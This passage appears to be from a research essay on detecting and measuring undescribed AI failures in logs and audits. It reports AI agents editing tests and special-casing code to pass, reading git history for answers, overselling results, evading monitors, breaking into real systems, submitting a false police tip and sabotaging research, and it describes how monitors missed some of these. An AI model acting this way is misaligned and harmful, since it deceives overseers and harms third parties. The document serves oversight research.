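All ten scores are multiples of one sixteenth, allowing for rounding, which suggests there were 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 fell from eight successes to three, and each of the other models lost two. A model could lose two by bad luck on a second attempt, so the evidence is strongest for MiniMax-M2.5. Its running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, as expected if it had to write the code itself.

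Once the researchers knew about the exploit, they could count it with a simple text search for git log and a few related commands. The search matched 163 of MiniMax-M2.5's 940 actions, or 17.3%.

### Two rediscoveries and the effort saved

Zhong and colleagues also checked whether Hodoscope would find two known exploits. ImpossibleBench gives agents coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating. The researchers compared about 26,000 of GPT-5's actions on these tasks with about 7,000 on the ordinary versions. Several clusters appeared only in the impossible tasks. In some, GPT-5 had edited the tests, and in others it had added special cases to the program so that the tests would pass.

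The other exploit involved iQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model. Its developers had tested it on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, using outdated files in which the project history still contained the fixes. Only 79 of the model's 4,006 actions (2.0%) used git log, which shows that history, but they formed a clear cluster when the researchers compared the model with four others.

Each investigation took less than ten minutes of review and at most 12 actions. The study describes the rediscoveries as blind, but Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create ImpossibleBench and knew what cheating on it looked like. Someone without that knowledge might have needed longer.

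To measure how much effort Hodoscope saved, the researchers wrote strict rules for clear-cut misbehaviour and recorded where the first match appeared on the reading list. On average, it came first for Commit0, fourth for ImpossibleBench and third for iQuest-Coder-V1. Random reading took 6, 91 and 29 actions respectively, so Hodoscope reduced the effort by a factor of 6 to 23.

The comparison between groups was crucial only for ImpossibleBench, where the tool needed 62 actions without it. Commit0 still needed only one and iQuest-Coder-V1 only four. A standard outlier-detection method, which looked for actions that didn't fit the other groups' clusters, needed 4, 20 and 87 actions, even though the researchers had used the known answers to choose its settings. This method could not distinguish a one-off oddity from repeated behavior.

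Bad actions made up 1.1% to 17.3% of the total in these tests, and the saving may be smaller for rarer failures. Zhong and colleagues warn that a misbehaviour found in very few runs may not form a visible cluster. If a fraction p of actions is bad, someone reading at random needs to read about 1/p of them to find one. For a failure at OpenAI's threshold for GPT-5.4, 2.86 in 100,000, that is about 35,000 actions, and a 23-fold saving would still leave about 1,500 to read.

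The reading list also can't be used to estimate a rate, because the tool selected its items for being distinctive. The first 20 items contained an average of 5.6 instances for Commit0, 1.2 for ImpossibleBench and 1.3 for iQuest-Coder-V1. Treating those items as typical would have given rates of 28%, 6% and 6.5%, whereas the strict rules gave 17.3%, 1.1% and 3.3%.

### The judge that called an exploit routine

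Zhong and colleagues have people make the judgement because they don't trust language models to recognise new kinds of misbehaviour. They took a run in which iQuest-Coder-V1 used git log to retrieve the correct fix, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether the action was suspicious. Claude called it "a routine investigation step". When they described the exploit and asked again, Claude recognised it immediately.

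This example involves one action and one judge, so we can infer little from it about how often judges fail in this way. Programmers do use git log routinely, and it was cheating here only because the history contained the answer. The judge had no reason to suspect that until the researchers mentioned it.

### Users' reactions

Chatbot users often react when something goes wrong, even if they don't complain outright. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI used these reactions to search past ChatGPT conversations. Without a list of failures to look for, reasoning models searched for conversations in which the user's mood had worsened and judged whether ChatGPT had caused the change. They then grouped the problems they found by theme.

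A reader who saw only ChatGPT's replies could easily miss some of the problems. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user later reported that all the data was gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours. Another user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its centre was. ChatGPT described a different earthquake and, when questioned, insisted that there was no evidence of a recent one in the area. In a milder case, ChatGPT ended eight consecutive replies by asking whether the user wanted it to continue, though any one of these questions would have been harmless.

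Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. This makes them a good place to look, but most violations may still be elsewhere. Suppose mood worsens in a share s of conversations, and violations are twice as common in these as in the rest. These conversations then contain

2s/(1 + s)

of all the conversations with violations. If s is 10%, this comes to 18%, so the other 82% are in conversations where the user's mood did not worsen. Sheahan gives neither s nor the underlying rate of violations, so the doubling can't be converted into a failure rate.

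OpenAI compared judges on a separate set of conversations that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 detected misalignment better than o3, an older reasoning model, which did better than the still older o1. More capable judges also matched the experts' 0-to-7 severity ratings more closely. More thinking effort helped too, but less than greater capability did. Sheahan concludes that o1, which was only about a year old, had not been capable enough for this kind of audit.

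By design, the set had a higher proportion of bad behaviour than real traffic, which makes a judge's flags look more reliable than they would be in use. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. About 95% of its flags will be right if half the conversations are bad, but fewer than 2% will be right if one in 1,000 is bad.

As a further check, the judges compared GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 using only the text of real conversations. They found, for example, that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o, which matched complaints on social media that it was less warm. This confirms that the judges notice differences between models, but people already knew about these ones.

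### Failures that leave users content

A search based on users' worsening mood would miss failures that they enjoy, such as ChatGPT claiming to reveal the mysteries of the universe, and failures that users never discover, such as calculator hacking.

Harm to other people is visible only if the user happens to become upset. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT suggested increasingly forceful tactics to a user who wanted to make a girl cry. The judges found the conversation because the user grew anxious about getting a response from the girl, whose feelings were not in the log. In another example, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch because the mood signal came from the distress the user described in the messages. The judges would probably have missed a calm scammer.

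The signal is also weak for agents that work unsupervised. If an agent changes a company's files overnight, nobody is there to get annoyed, and the first complaint may arrive by email and never enter the log.

### Counting a named failure in old logs

Once a search has found a failure and someone has written a rule for identifying it, an analyst can count how often it occurs in stored logs, ideally logs that were not used to find it.

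*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes such a count by the research organisation Transluce. The idea came from a blog post by Ryan Greenblatt about coding agents that create a false impression of success. Zhang's team read individual sessions and chose to measure overselling, such as declaring an unfinished task complete, and monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens the review of its work without permission.

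For each behaviour, the team gave a language model an informal description and some annotated examples. The model expanded these into instructions for a grader, with a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples. The team rewrote the instructions by hand where necessary. The grader marked a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code into a live product.

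In SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, the grader found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions and severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788. In more than 3,600 of Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The rules were the same, so the difference must come mainly from the users, their tasks and the models they chose. The rates from either set of sessions would have been a poor estimate of the rates in the other.

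The examples that led to a discovery don't always make good instructions for a grader. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from Hodoscope's clusters to a prompt that already told a grader to look for cheating. They set each grader to raise false alarms on 5% of honest runs. With the examples, the share of cheating runs that GPT-4.1 caught rose from 36.3% to 43.7%. For GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger grader, it fell from 86.0% to 58.0%, perhaps because the examples narrowed its search to those particular tricks. An analyst who writes a rule straight after a discovery should therefore also test it on other instances.

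### Goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. This failure was simple enough to count with a text search.

The first users to complain, in November 2025, said that the model was oddly overfamiliar and did not mention goblins. Their complaints led OpenAI to check the model's replies for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. OpenAI then checked whether each reply contained either word, and found that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

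These are relative increases, so an increase of 175% could mean that goblins went from appearing in one reply in a million to 2.75 in a million, or from one in 100 to 2.75 in 100. OpenAI gives no absolute rate in the text, but says the prevalence did not look especially alarming at the time.

After the launch of GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed even more mentions of creatures, and a comparison between groups of users pointed to the cause. ChatGPT let people choose its personality, and the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then examined how this personality was trained and found that, in 76.2% of the data sets it checked, one reward signal gave higher scores to replies with goblins or gremlins. The habit had also spread to replies without the Nerdy personality.

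The original rule, which counted mentions of goblins and gremlins, was too narrow. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training data, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so adding frogs to the count would have introduced mostly false alarms.

GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company gave it an instruction in Codex, its coding agent. The wording that Willison published names the six creatures and "other animals or creatures", with an exception for when they are clearly relevant to the user's question. A text search can't apply that exception, so a count based on the instruction would need a grader that can judge whether each mention is clearly relevant.

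### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Serious failures can be much harder to count than goblins. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

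The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed these in the second stage and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

A two-stage search saves a lot of reading, but it counts a failure only if both stages catch it. If each stage catches 90% of the relevant transcripts that reach it, the whole search catches only 81%. The search found the four incidents again, which was a useful check, though its designers already knew about them. In a separate test, a monitor that read the models' reasoning missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because Claude's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

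The choice of denominator matters even more here. If each run counts as one transcript, the six runs in the first three incidents make up about 4.3 in 100,000 of the transcripts in the original search. The seven runs in all four incidents make up about 1.5 in 100 million of those in the larger search. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because the larger search included a huge number of transcripts in which Claude was never asked to attack anything. Neither rate is the chance that Claude would attack a real system if given a security exercise and accidentally connected to the internet. To estimate that chance, Anthropic would have to count only the runs in which both conditions held.

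### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four categories of less severe behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

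One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

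Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until September 28, when the company found it in its own test logs, where it had been for 72 days. No user had been present to complain, and the only people it could have misled never read it.

Anthropic's category for this behaviour is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have. A person could recognise a case from that description, but a grader would need more detail. The task instructions told Claude not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. A grader that checked only for logins, purchases and deleted data would have passed the false tip. A grader that flagged every submitted form would also have flagged harmless searches of library catalogues.

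Anthropic presents these cases as examples, and a list of examples doesn't give a rate. To calculate one, the company would need to know how many times Claude came across a sensitive form and could have submitted it. A model that sends one false tip after seeing ten such forms is much more worrying than one that does so after seeing a million, but either model would add one case to the list.

The tip came to light 19 days after Anthropic reported the results of its search of 481 million transcripts. The two findings are compatible even if the tip was among those transcripts. The September search ruled out only incidents about as severe as a break-in, and Anthropic considers the behaviour in the October report significantly less severe.

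## Whether a reviewer would recognise a failure nobody has described

The four views differ first on what happens when someone reads a record of an undescribed failure. The singleton method and the cap on each unseen type both need a reviewer, human or language model, to notice that something has gone wrong. On the strict view, a reviewer with nothing particular to look for will usually miss the failure. Several experiments now give some idea of how often this happens.

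### How recall changes the bound

Suppose reviewers catch a share s of the real instances of a failure that occurs at rate p. The chance that a randomly drawn item shows the failure and that the reviewers catch it is then ps. Putting ps in place of p in the equation behind the rule of three gives (1 − ps)^n = 0.05, so if the reviewers find nothing in n items, the 95% upper bound is

p ≈ 3/(ns)

For 700,000 replies, the bound is the familiar 4.3 in a million if recall is perfect (s = 1), and 43 in a million if s is 0.1. If s is zero, the equation has no solution and the clean record places no limit on the rate, because the reviewers would report nothing even if every reply showed the failure.

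Mediocre reviewers are therefore good enough for many purposes. A team that misses nine in ten instances can still rule out any rate above about 1 in 23,000. The main worry is that s might be close to zero for some failures and nobody would know which ones.

Average recall can hide differences in recall between failure types. If reviewers catch every instance of one type and no instance of nine others, their average recall is 10%, but the bound of 43 in a million is wrong for all ten types, because it should be 4.3 in a million for the first and the other nine have no bound. The cap for GPT-5.4 avoids this problem by assuming perfect recall for any type with at least ten instances.

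### Why recall on known failures may not carry over

A developer can measure recall for a known failure by giving reviewers items that experts have already labelled. If the reviewers catch 90 of 100 instances, s is about 0.9 for that failure. Recall is probably lower for unknown failures, because failures that are easier to notice tend to become known first.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) shows how hard it is to get around this. It tests an AI tool that looks for errors in benchmarks, using 12 defects in a benchmark of 102 scientific tasks. Auditing had uncovered the defects, and the benchmark's authors had confirmed them. The paper acknowledges that there may be others. A tool that found all 12 would have perfect recall on the known defects, but its recall on any others would be unknown.

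Reviewers of known failures also have a description to work from, which can matter a great deal. The AI judge found nothing odd in a git log command until researchers explained the exploit. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors without access to a model's internals did not detect its secret loyalty until researchers told them whom it served.

A description can also help an auditor provoke a failure. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had AI auditors try to make coding agents cheat. When the auditors could read transcripts of the agent from a benchmark about cheating, the agents' cheating scores rose in all four pairings of auditor and agent, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Most of the increase remained when the auditors had only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. The effect disappeared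 when the researchers framed cheating differently, and they found no consistent effect for sycophancy or harmful compliance.

### Planting a behaviour for auditors to find

The closest thing to a direct measurement is to plant a hidden behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. The researchers know what they planted, so they can score the auditors' answers.

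Anthropic ran such a game with human teams in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model). Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and people who know the answer can't play the same game again.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes AI agents that audit other models. One agent played a game in which it had to find a model's hidden goal, using chat, interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal activity) and a search of the training data. It won 13% of the time, often failing because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Just four independent attempts at 13% each would include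 at least one success 43% of the time. The copies therefore probably tended to miss the answer for the same reasons, although the pooled agent also had to choose among their findings.

A second agent held hundreds of probing conversations at once and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but it did so by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to read. A third agent had an easier job because researchers told it which behaviour to build a test for. Its tests correctly separated models with the behaviour from those without it in 88% of runs.

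Interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning the original game. Someone who reviews deployment logs usually has neither.

### AuditBench

AuditBench is a larger set of such games. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour through either sample conversations or invented documents about the model, then used two methods to train the models not to disclose it.

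The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. By default, it could only chat with the target model and write the instructions the target received before each conversation. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the run as a success if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the most useful extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

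The agent's success varied widely between behaviours. With chat alone, it identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. In one version that was sceptical of AI regulation, it found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Success also depended on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% with the hardest.

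In some failed runs, the agent had the relevant evidence but misinterpreted it. One model's planted behaviour was to become steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries from another auditing tool described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. The GPT-5.4 study's adjudication of whether a failure type is new could go wrong in the same way. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, but coming up with the right hypothesis is much harder. Hempel made a similar point sixty years earlier.

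These success rates can't directly replace s in the formula, because s is the share of instances that a reader catches. The AuditBench agent had to provoke the behaviour as well as recognise it, whereas logs already contain whatever users provoked. But the agent also knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Even so, it missed the planted behaviour 42% of the time with its best tool, far from the perfect recall that the GPT-5.4 cap assumes.

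### Reading transcripts for sabotage

Two other experiments come closer to log review, because the auditors mainly read transcripts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor had two hours to classify five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three of them had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but had not been trained to hide it. An AI agent had generated and scored about 2,100 test transcripts. The human auditor classified all five versions correctly.

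The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had scored nearly all the individual acts of sabotage as suspicious, but the averages didn't reveal them because they covered thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other erratic behaviour. The auditor found many of the clearest examples by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for "bizarre behavior", a category that isn't specific to any particular failure. This is encouraging for finding undescribed failures, although the auditor knew that the game was about sabotage.

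Subtler sabotage is much harder to see. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested whether auditors could identify 33 sabotage mechanisms planted in records of research. People with AI assistance scored 21.9% on average, with half credit for partial answers. Two of the strongest AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 32.6% and 37.1%. If reviewers caught failures at these rates and found none in 700,000 replies, the bound would be about 20 in a million for the people and 12 in a million for Claude. But the scores are averages over mechanisms, so recall could be far lower for any particular one.

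A reviewer could reach perfect recall by flagging everything, so these figures mean little without the false-alarm rate. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a model's answers and described its hidden quirk, with no list of candidates. When the model was an ordinary Llama with no planted quirk, Claude correctly said there was none only about half the time. Most of the false alarms were vague, harmless-sounding goals that would fit almost any model. At that false-alarm rate, a company reviewing 700,000 replies would have about 350,000 suspicions to check.

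### How closely planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Researchers can plant only behaviours that they have thought of and can describe. These experiments can therefore show how well auditors recognise behaviours that somebody else has imagined, but they cannot test whether auditors would recognise a failure that nobody could have imagined.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a behaviour into a model narrowly may leave traces that make it easier to find than one that arose naturally. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They trained each quirk into small models in seven ways, adjusting the training so that the versions showed the quirk about equally often.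 The same tools for examining a model's internal activity detected the quirk easily in some versions and hardly at all in others. Mixing the quirk into a model's original training, which is probably closer to how real quirks develop, often made it harder to find.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found the opposite effect. Planting a behaviour can damage a model in other ways, and one published set of models kept only 85.7% of the original model's chat-quality score. When the researchers retrained these models with a gentler method, one tool for looking inside models improved most on those that had recovered most of their general ability. More realistic models could therefore be harder or easier to audit, depending on what makes them realistic. Both studies are mainly about examining models' internals, so neither provides much evidence on how visible a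 natural failure would be in a transcript.

Some planted behaviours are conspicuous even in ordinary text. In Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, 15.2% of 18,584 passages from smaller AuditBench models mentioned fictional names from their training documents. In a sample of 300 such passages, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as if it were fact. A natural failure would not leave such obvious signs. One of AuditBench's developers replied that its main results came from the Llama models, which were not part of that count.

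### Failures that users don't react to

Users read far more replies than any auditor does, and some developers treat user complaints as a warning system. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, estimated how much such a system would miss. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The model labelled 62,557 of them as containing a failure. Users gave no sign of a problem in 79% of these conversations, reacted in 12%, and reacted to some problems but not others in the remaining 9%. A search based on users' reactions could therefore find at most 21% of the conversations with failures.

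The most common silent failures included wrong answers that ChatGPT gave with complete confidence and plausible answers to questions the user hadn't asked. Users reacted most often in software development, where a mistake tends to show up as soon as someone runs the code.

A silent user may still have noticed the mistake. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so anyone who saw the mistake and left counted as silent. Among longer conversations, the silent share was 50%.

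Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is good evidence that newer models fail less. Most of the remaining failures were again "invisible", but no user received the new replies, so nobody could have reacted to them. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether users notice newer models' failures.

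Claude put only ten conversations in a category for failures that fitted none of the study's other descriptions. Potts and Sudhof take this as a sign that they have few blind spots. But Claude could use that category only for a conversation it had already judged a failure. Any failure it didn't recognise would be among the 37,443 conversations it labelled as successes.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

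Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, putting them back, and checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. The method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate how many failure types a pair of reviewers has missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 types, another finds 20, and 12 types are on both lists. The first reviewer found 12 of the second's 20 types, or 60%. If the first reviewer also found 60% of all types, the total is

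30/0.6 = 30 × 20/12 = 50

Together they found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different types, so about 12 are still missing. The method doesn't require anyone to know the true list, which makes it attractive for undefined failures.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find a type whether or not the first reviewer found it. That is rarely true, because some failures are easier to see than others. Suppose there are 100 types, of which 20 are easy to see and 80 are hard. The first reviewer finds 90% of the easy types and 15% of the hard ones, or 18 + 12 = 30. The second finds 60% and 10%, or 12 + 8 = 20. If they work independently, they will share on average 10.8 easy types and 1.2 hard ones, which again makes 12. The estimate is still 50, which implies that the reviewers missed 12 types, but they missed 62.

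Types that neither reviewer can recognise don't affect the three counts, so there could be any number of them. Two similar language models are especially likely to share such blind spots. In the extreme case, two identical models would find the same 30 types, and the formula would estimate a total of 30 × 30/30 = 30, with none missing.

Models can also agree because they work from the same report, and a mistake in that report would mislead all of them. In Potts and Sudhof's study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 86% of their judgements about failure when each read the conversations directly. Agreement rose to 94% when both worked instead from the same short report, which listed signals that they and a third model had tagged.

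Reviewers with different strengths cause the opposite error. If one is good at spotting faulty code and the other bad manners, their lists will hardly overlap and the formula will overestimate the total. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* found that different models were better at catching different kinds of defects. A varied pair is safer for a developer who wants to avoid false reassurance.

### Harms that no single conversation shows

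A reviewer who reads one conversation at a time cannot see some failures. Wang and colleagues trained medical models to have biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. A low dose can be a reasonable choice, so a doctor who read one such answer might see nothing wrong with it. The doctor could detect the bias only by comparing answers for otherwise similar patients.

For a reviewer who reads the answers separately, s is zero, and reading 70 million of them would be no better than reading 700,000. Comparing answers between groups of patients takes far fewer. If a model recommended the low dose to 55% of one group and 50% of another, about 1,600 patients from each group would be enough to detect the difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. But someone has to decide to compare patients by race, which is only one of many ways to group them.

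A reviewer who reads conversations one at a time could miss harm that builds up in one person. A chatbot might comfort a lonely user every evening for six months while the user gradually stops seeing friends. Each conversation might be kind and sensible. To notice the harm, a reviewer would need to read the conversations together, and might still need to know something about the user's life.

When the damage comes later, a developer can sometimes add the missing evidence to the record. A company could take a random sample of the servers its AI agent set up and later check how many had been broken into. That would count an outcome, as the heart-drug trial counted deaths, but the company would have to wait a year for the result.

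### What remains after developers fix what they see

Developers try to remove the failures that reviewers find, so the remaining failures are increasingly those that reviewers miss. Suppose a model has 80 obvious failure types, each of which a review finds with a probability of 90%, and 20 subtle ones, each of which it finds with a probability of 10%. After every review, the developer completely fixes whatever turned up. On average, three reviews go like this:

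| Review | Obvious types present | Subtle types present | Types found | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 20 | 74 | 74% |
| Second | 8 | 18 | 9 | 35% |
| Third | 0.8 | 16.2 | 2.3 | 14% |

About 15 types of failure remain after the third review, nearly all of them subtle. The drop in discoveries from 74 to 9 to about 2 makes the model look closer to faultless than it is. A developer who measured 74% recall at the first review and still used that figure after the third would overstate recall by a factor of five.

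Training can make this worse by removing the signs of a failure but not the failure. Sheshadri and colleagues did this deliberately. They collected conversations in which their models disclosed the hidden behaviour, rewrote the replies to remove the disclosure, and trained the models on the new versions. The models then disclosed the behaviour much less often but still had it. A company that trains a model to satisfy its graders risks doing the same by accident.

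The effect is weaker when a fix removes a cause instead of a symptom. The reward that encouraged OpenAI's models to mention goblins also seems to have led them to mention raccoons and pigeons, which nobody was counting at first. Correcting such a reward can eliminate failures that no reviewer has noticed.

### More capable reviewers

Optimists about audits reply that reviewers are improving quickly. The sabotage study supports them, since the best AI models identified more of the planted mechanisms than people with AI assistance did. The models were also better at telling sabotaged research from honest research. Given one record of each, GPT-6 Astra would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious about 74% of the time, compared with 59% for the people and 50% for guessing. OpenAI's comparison of its own judges also supports this view, because newer models detected misalignment better than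 older ones.

All this evidence comes from failures that somebody had already identified or planted, so it shows only that more capable models recognise more of the failures people can describe. The improvement probably extends to failures nobody has described, because a model that knows more medicine will notice more bad medical advice, whether or not anyone has listed that particular mistake. But raising recall from 20% to 40% only halves the bound, and no reviewer can find evidence that isn't in the record. A developer, like Wentworth's medieval lord, may also be unable to tell whether a cleverer reviewer's warning is true.

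The systems under review are also improving. Potts and Sudhof think their labels are reliable partly because Claude Opus 4.6 is so much more capable than the models that wrote the WildChat replies, and they note that nobody has this advantage when monitoring the newest models as they run. A company can regain it by keeping a sample of this year's conversations and having next year's models read them, although by then many users will have moved on to a different model.

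## What searching for everything at once does to the statistics

A reviewer who can recognise failures still has to decide which replies to read. Software can help by sorting replies into groups and reporting every group that has grown since the previous version of the model. This requires no list of failures, but with thousands of groups, some will grow by chance.

### Ten thousand comparisons

Suppose a company uses a program to sort its chatbot's replies into 10,000 clusters of similar behaviour, such as apologising for a mistake or suggesting a dose of medicine. The company calculates from its many old logs that a sample of the new version's replies should contain ten instances of each behaviour if nothing has changed.

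If the counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten, an unchanged behaviour will appear 16 or more times in about 4.9% of samples. For a single cluster, 16 instances would therefore trigger an alarm at the usual 5% level. Across 10,000 unchanged clusters, the same rule would raise nearly 500 false alarms.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which uses the union bound to divide the 5% risk equally among the tests. Each cluster's share is 0.05/10,000, or 5 in a million, which raises the alarm threshold from 16 instances to 28. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false alarm, below 5%.

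The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. If a behaviour has become twice as common, the company should expect 20 instances. The chance of seeing at least 16 is 84%, but the chance of seeing at least 28 is only 5%. Even when a behaviour has become three times as common, the corrected test misses the increase a third of the time.

Entirely new behaviour is easier to detect, but detecting it still takes more than a few instances. Suppose the company has equally large samples from both versions and finds a behaviour only in the new one. If the true rates were the same, each instance would be equally likely to come from either version, so all k instances would come from the new one with probability 1/2^k. Five instances are enough for a single test, since 1/32 is about 3%. If the company makes 10,000 comparisons, it needs 18 instances.

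### Accepting some false alarms

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict goal. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, so a company that holds it at 5% accepts that about one in 20 of its alarms will be false.

Their procedure starts with a p-value for each cluster, the probability of a count at least that high if nothing has changed. The company ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the largest k at which the k-th p-value is no more than

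k × α/N

where α is the false discovery rate it will accept and N is the number of tests. It then raises an alarm for the first k clusters. With 10,000 clusters and α = 5%, the 16th p-value can be as high as 80 in a million, whereas Bonferroni would require 5 in a million. Each clear change therefore makes it easier for weaker ones to qualify.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 behaviours have really doubled and the rest have not changed. On average, the rules compare roughly like this:

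| Rule | Instances needed | Real changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16 | 84 | 482 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 23 | 28 | 3 |
| False discovery rate of 5% | 25 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Bonferroni | 28 | 5 | 0.02 |

If nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. The procedure is therefore no more likely than Bonferroni's to report changes in an unchanged model, as long as its assumptions hold. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) states that the guarantee covers tests that are independent or positively correlated in a certain sense. A stricter version covers any dependence, but its thresholds for 10,000 tests are about ten times lower.

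### Choosing the groups after reading the logs

All these corrections require a known number of tests. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths* why an analyst who reads the logs before deciding what to compare needs a correction even for a single test.

Gelman and Loken give the example of a study that reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The researchers said they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken accept this. But the researchers had combined red and pink, and a difference in pink alone would also have fitted their theory. They had defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle and compared those days with all the others. Another team, publishing in the same journal that year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Different data could have led either team to a different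 comparison that seemed just as natural.

A p-value describes how often a procedure would produce a result at least as striking by chance, so it depends on what the analyst would have done with other data. Suppose an analyst notices 16 replies in which the new model gives careless medical advice to older people, when about ten would be expected from the old model's logs. A test of that one difference gives a p-value of 4.9%. But if the careless replies had been about children or antibiotics, or had been in Spanish, the analyst would have tested that instead. Nobody can list all the comparisons the analyst would have made with different logs.

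Automated searches can have the same problem. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method in which a language model notes differences between two models' replies, and software then clusters these differences. A company could count the clusters it found, but it could not count all the clusters that other replies would have produced.

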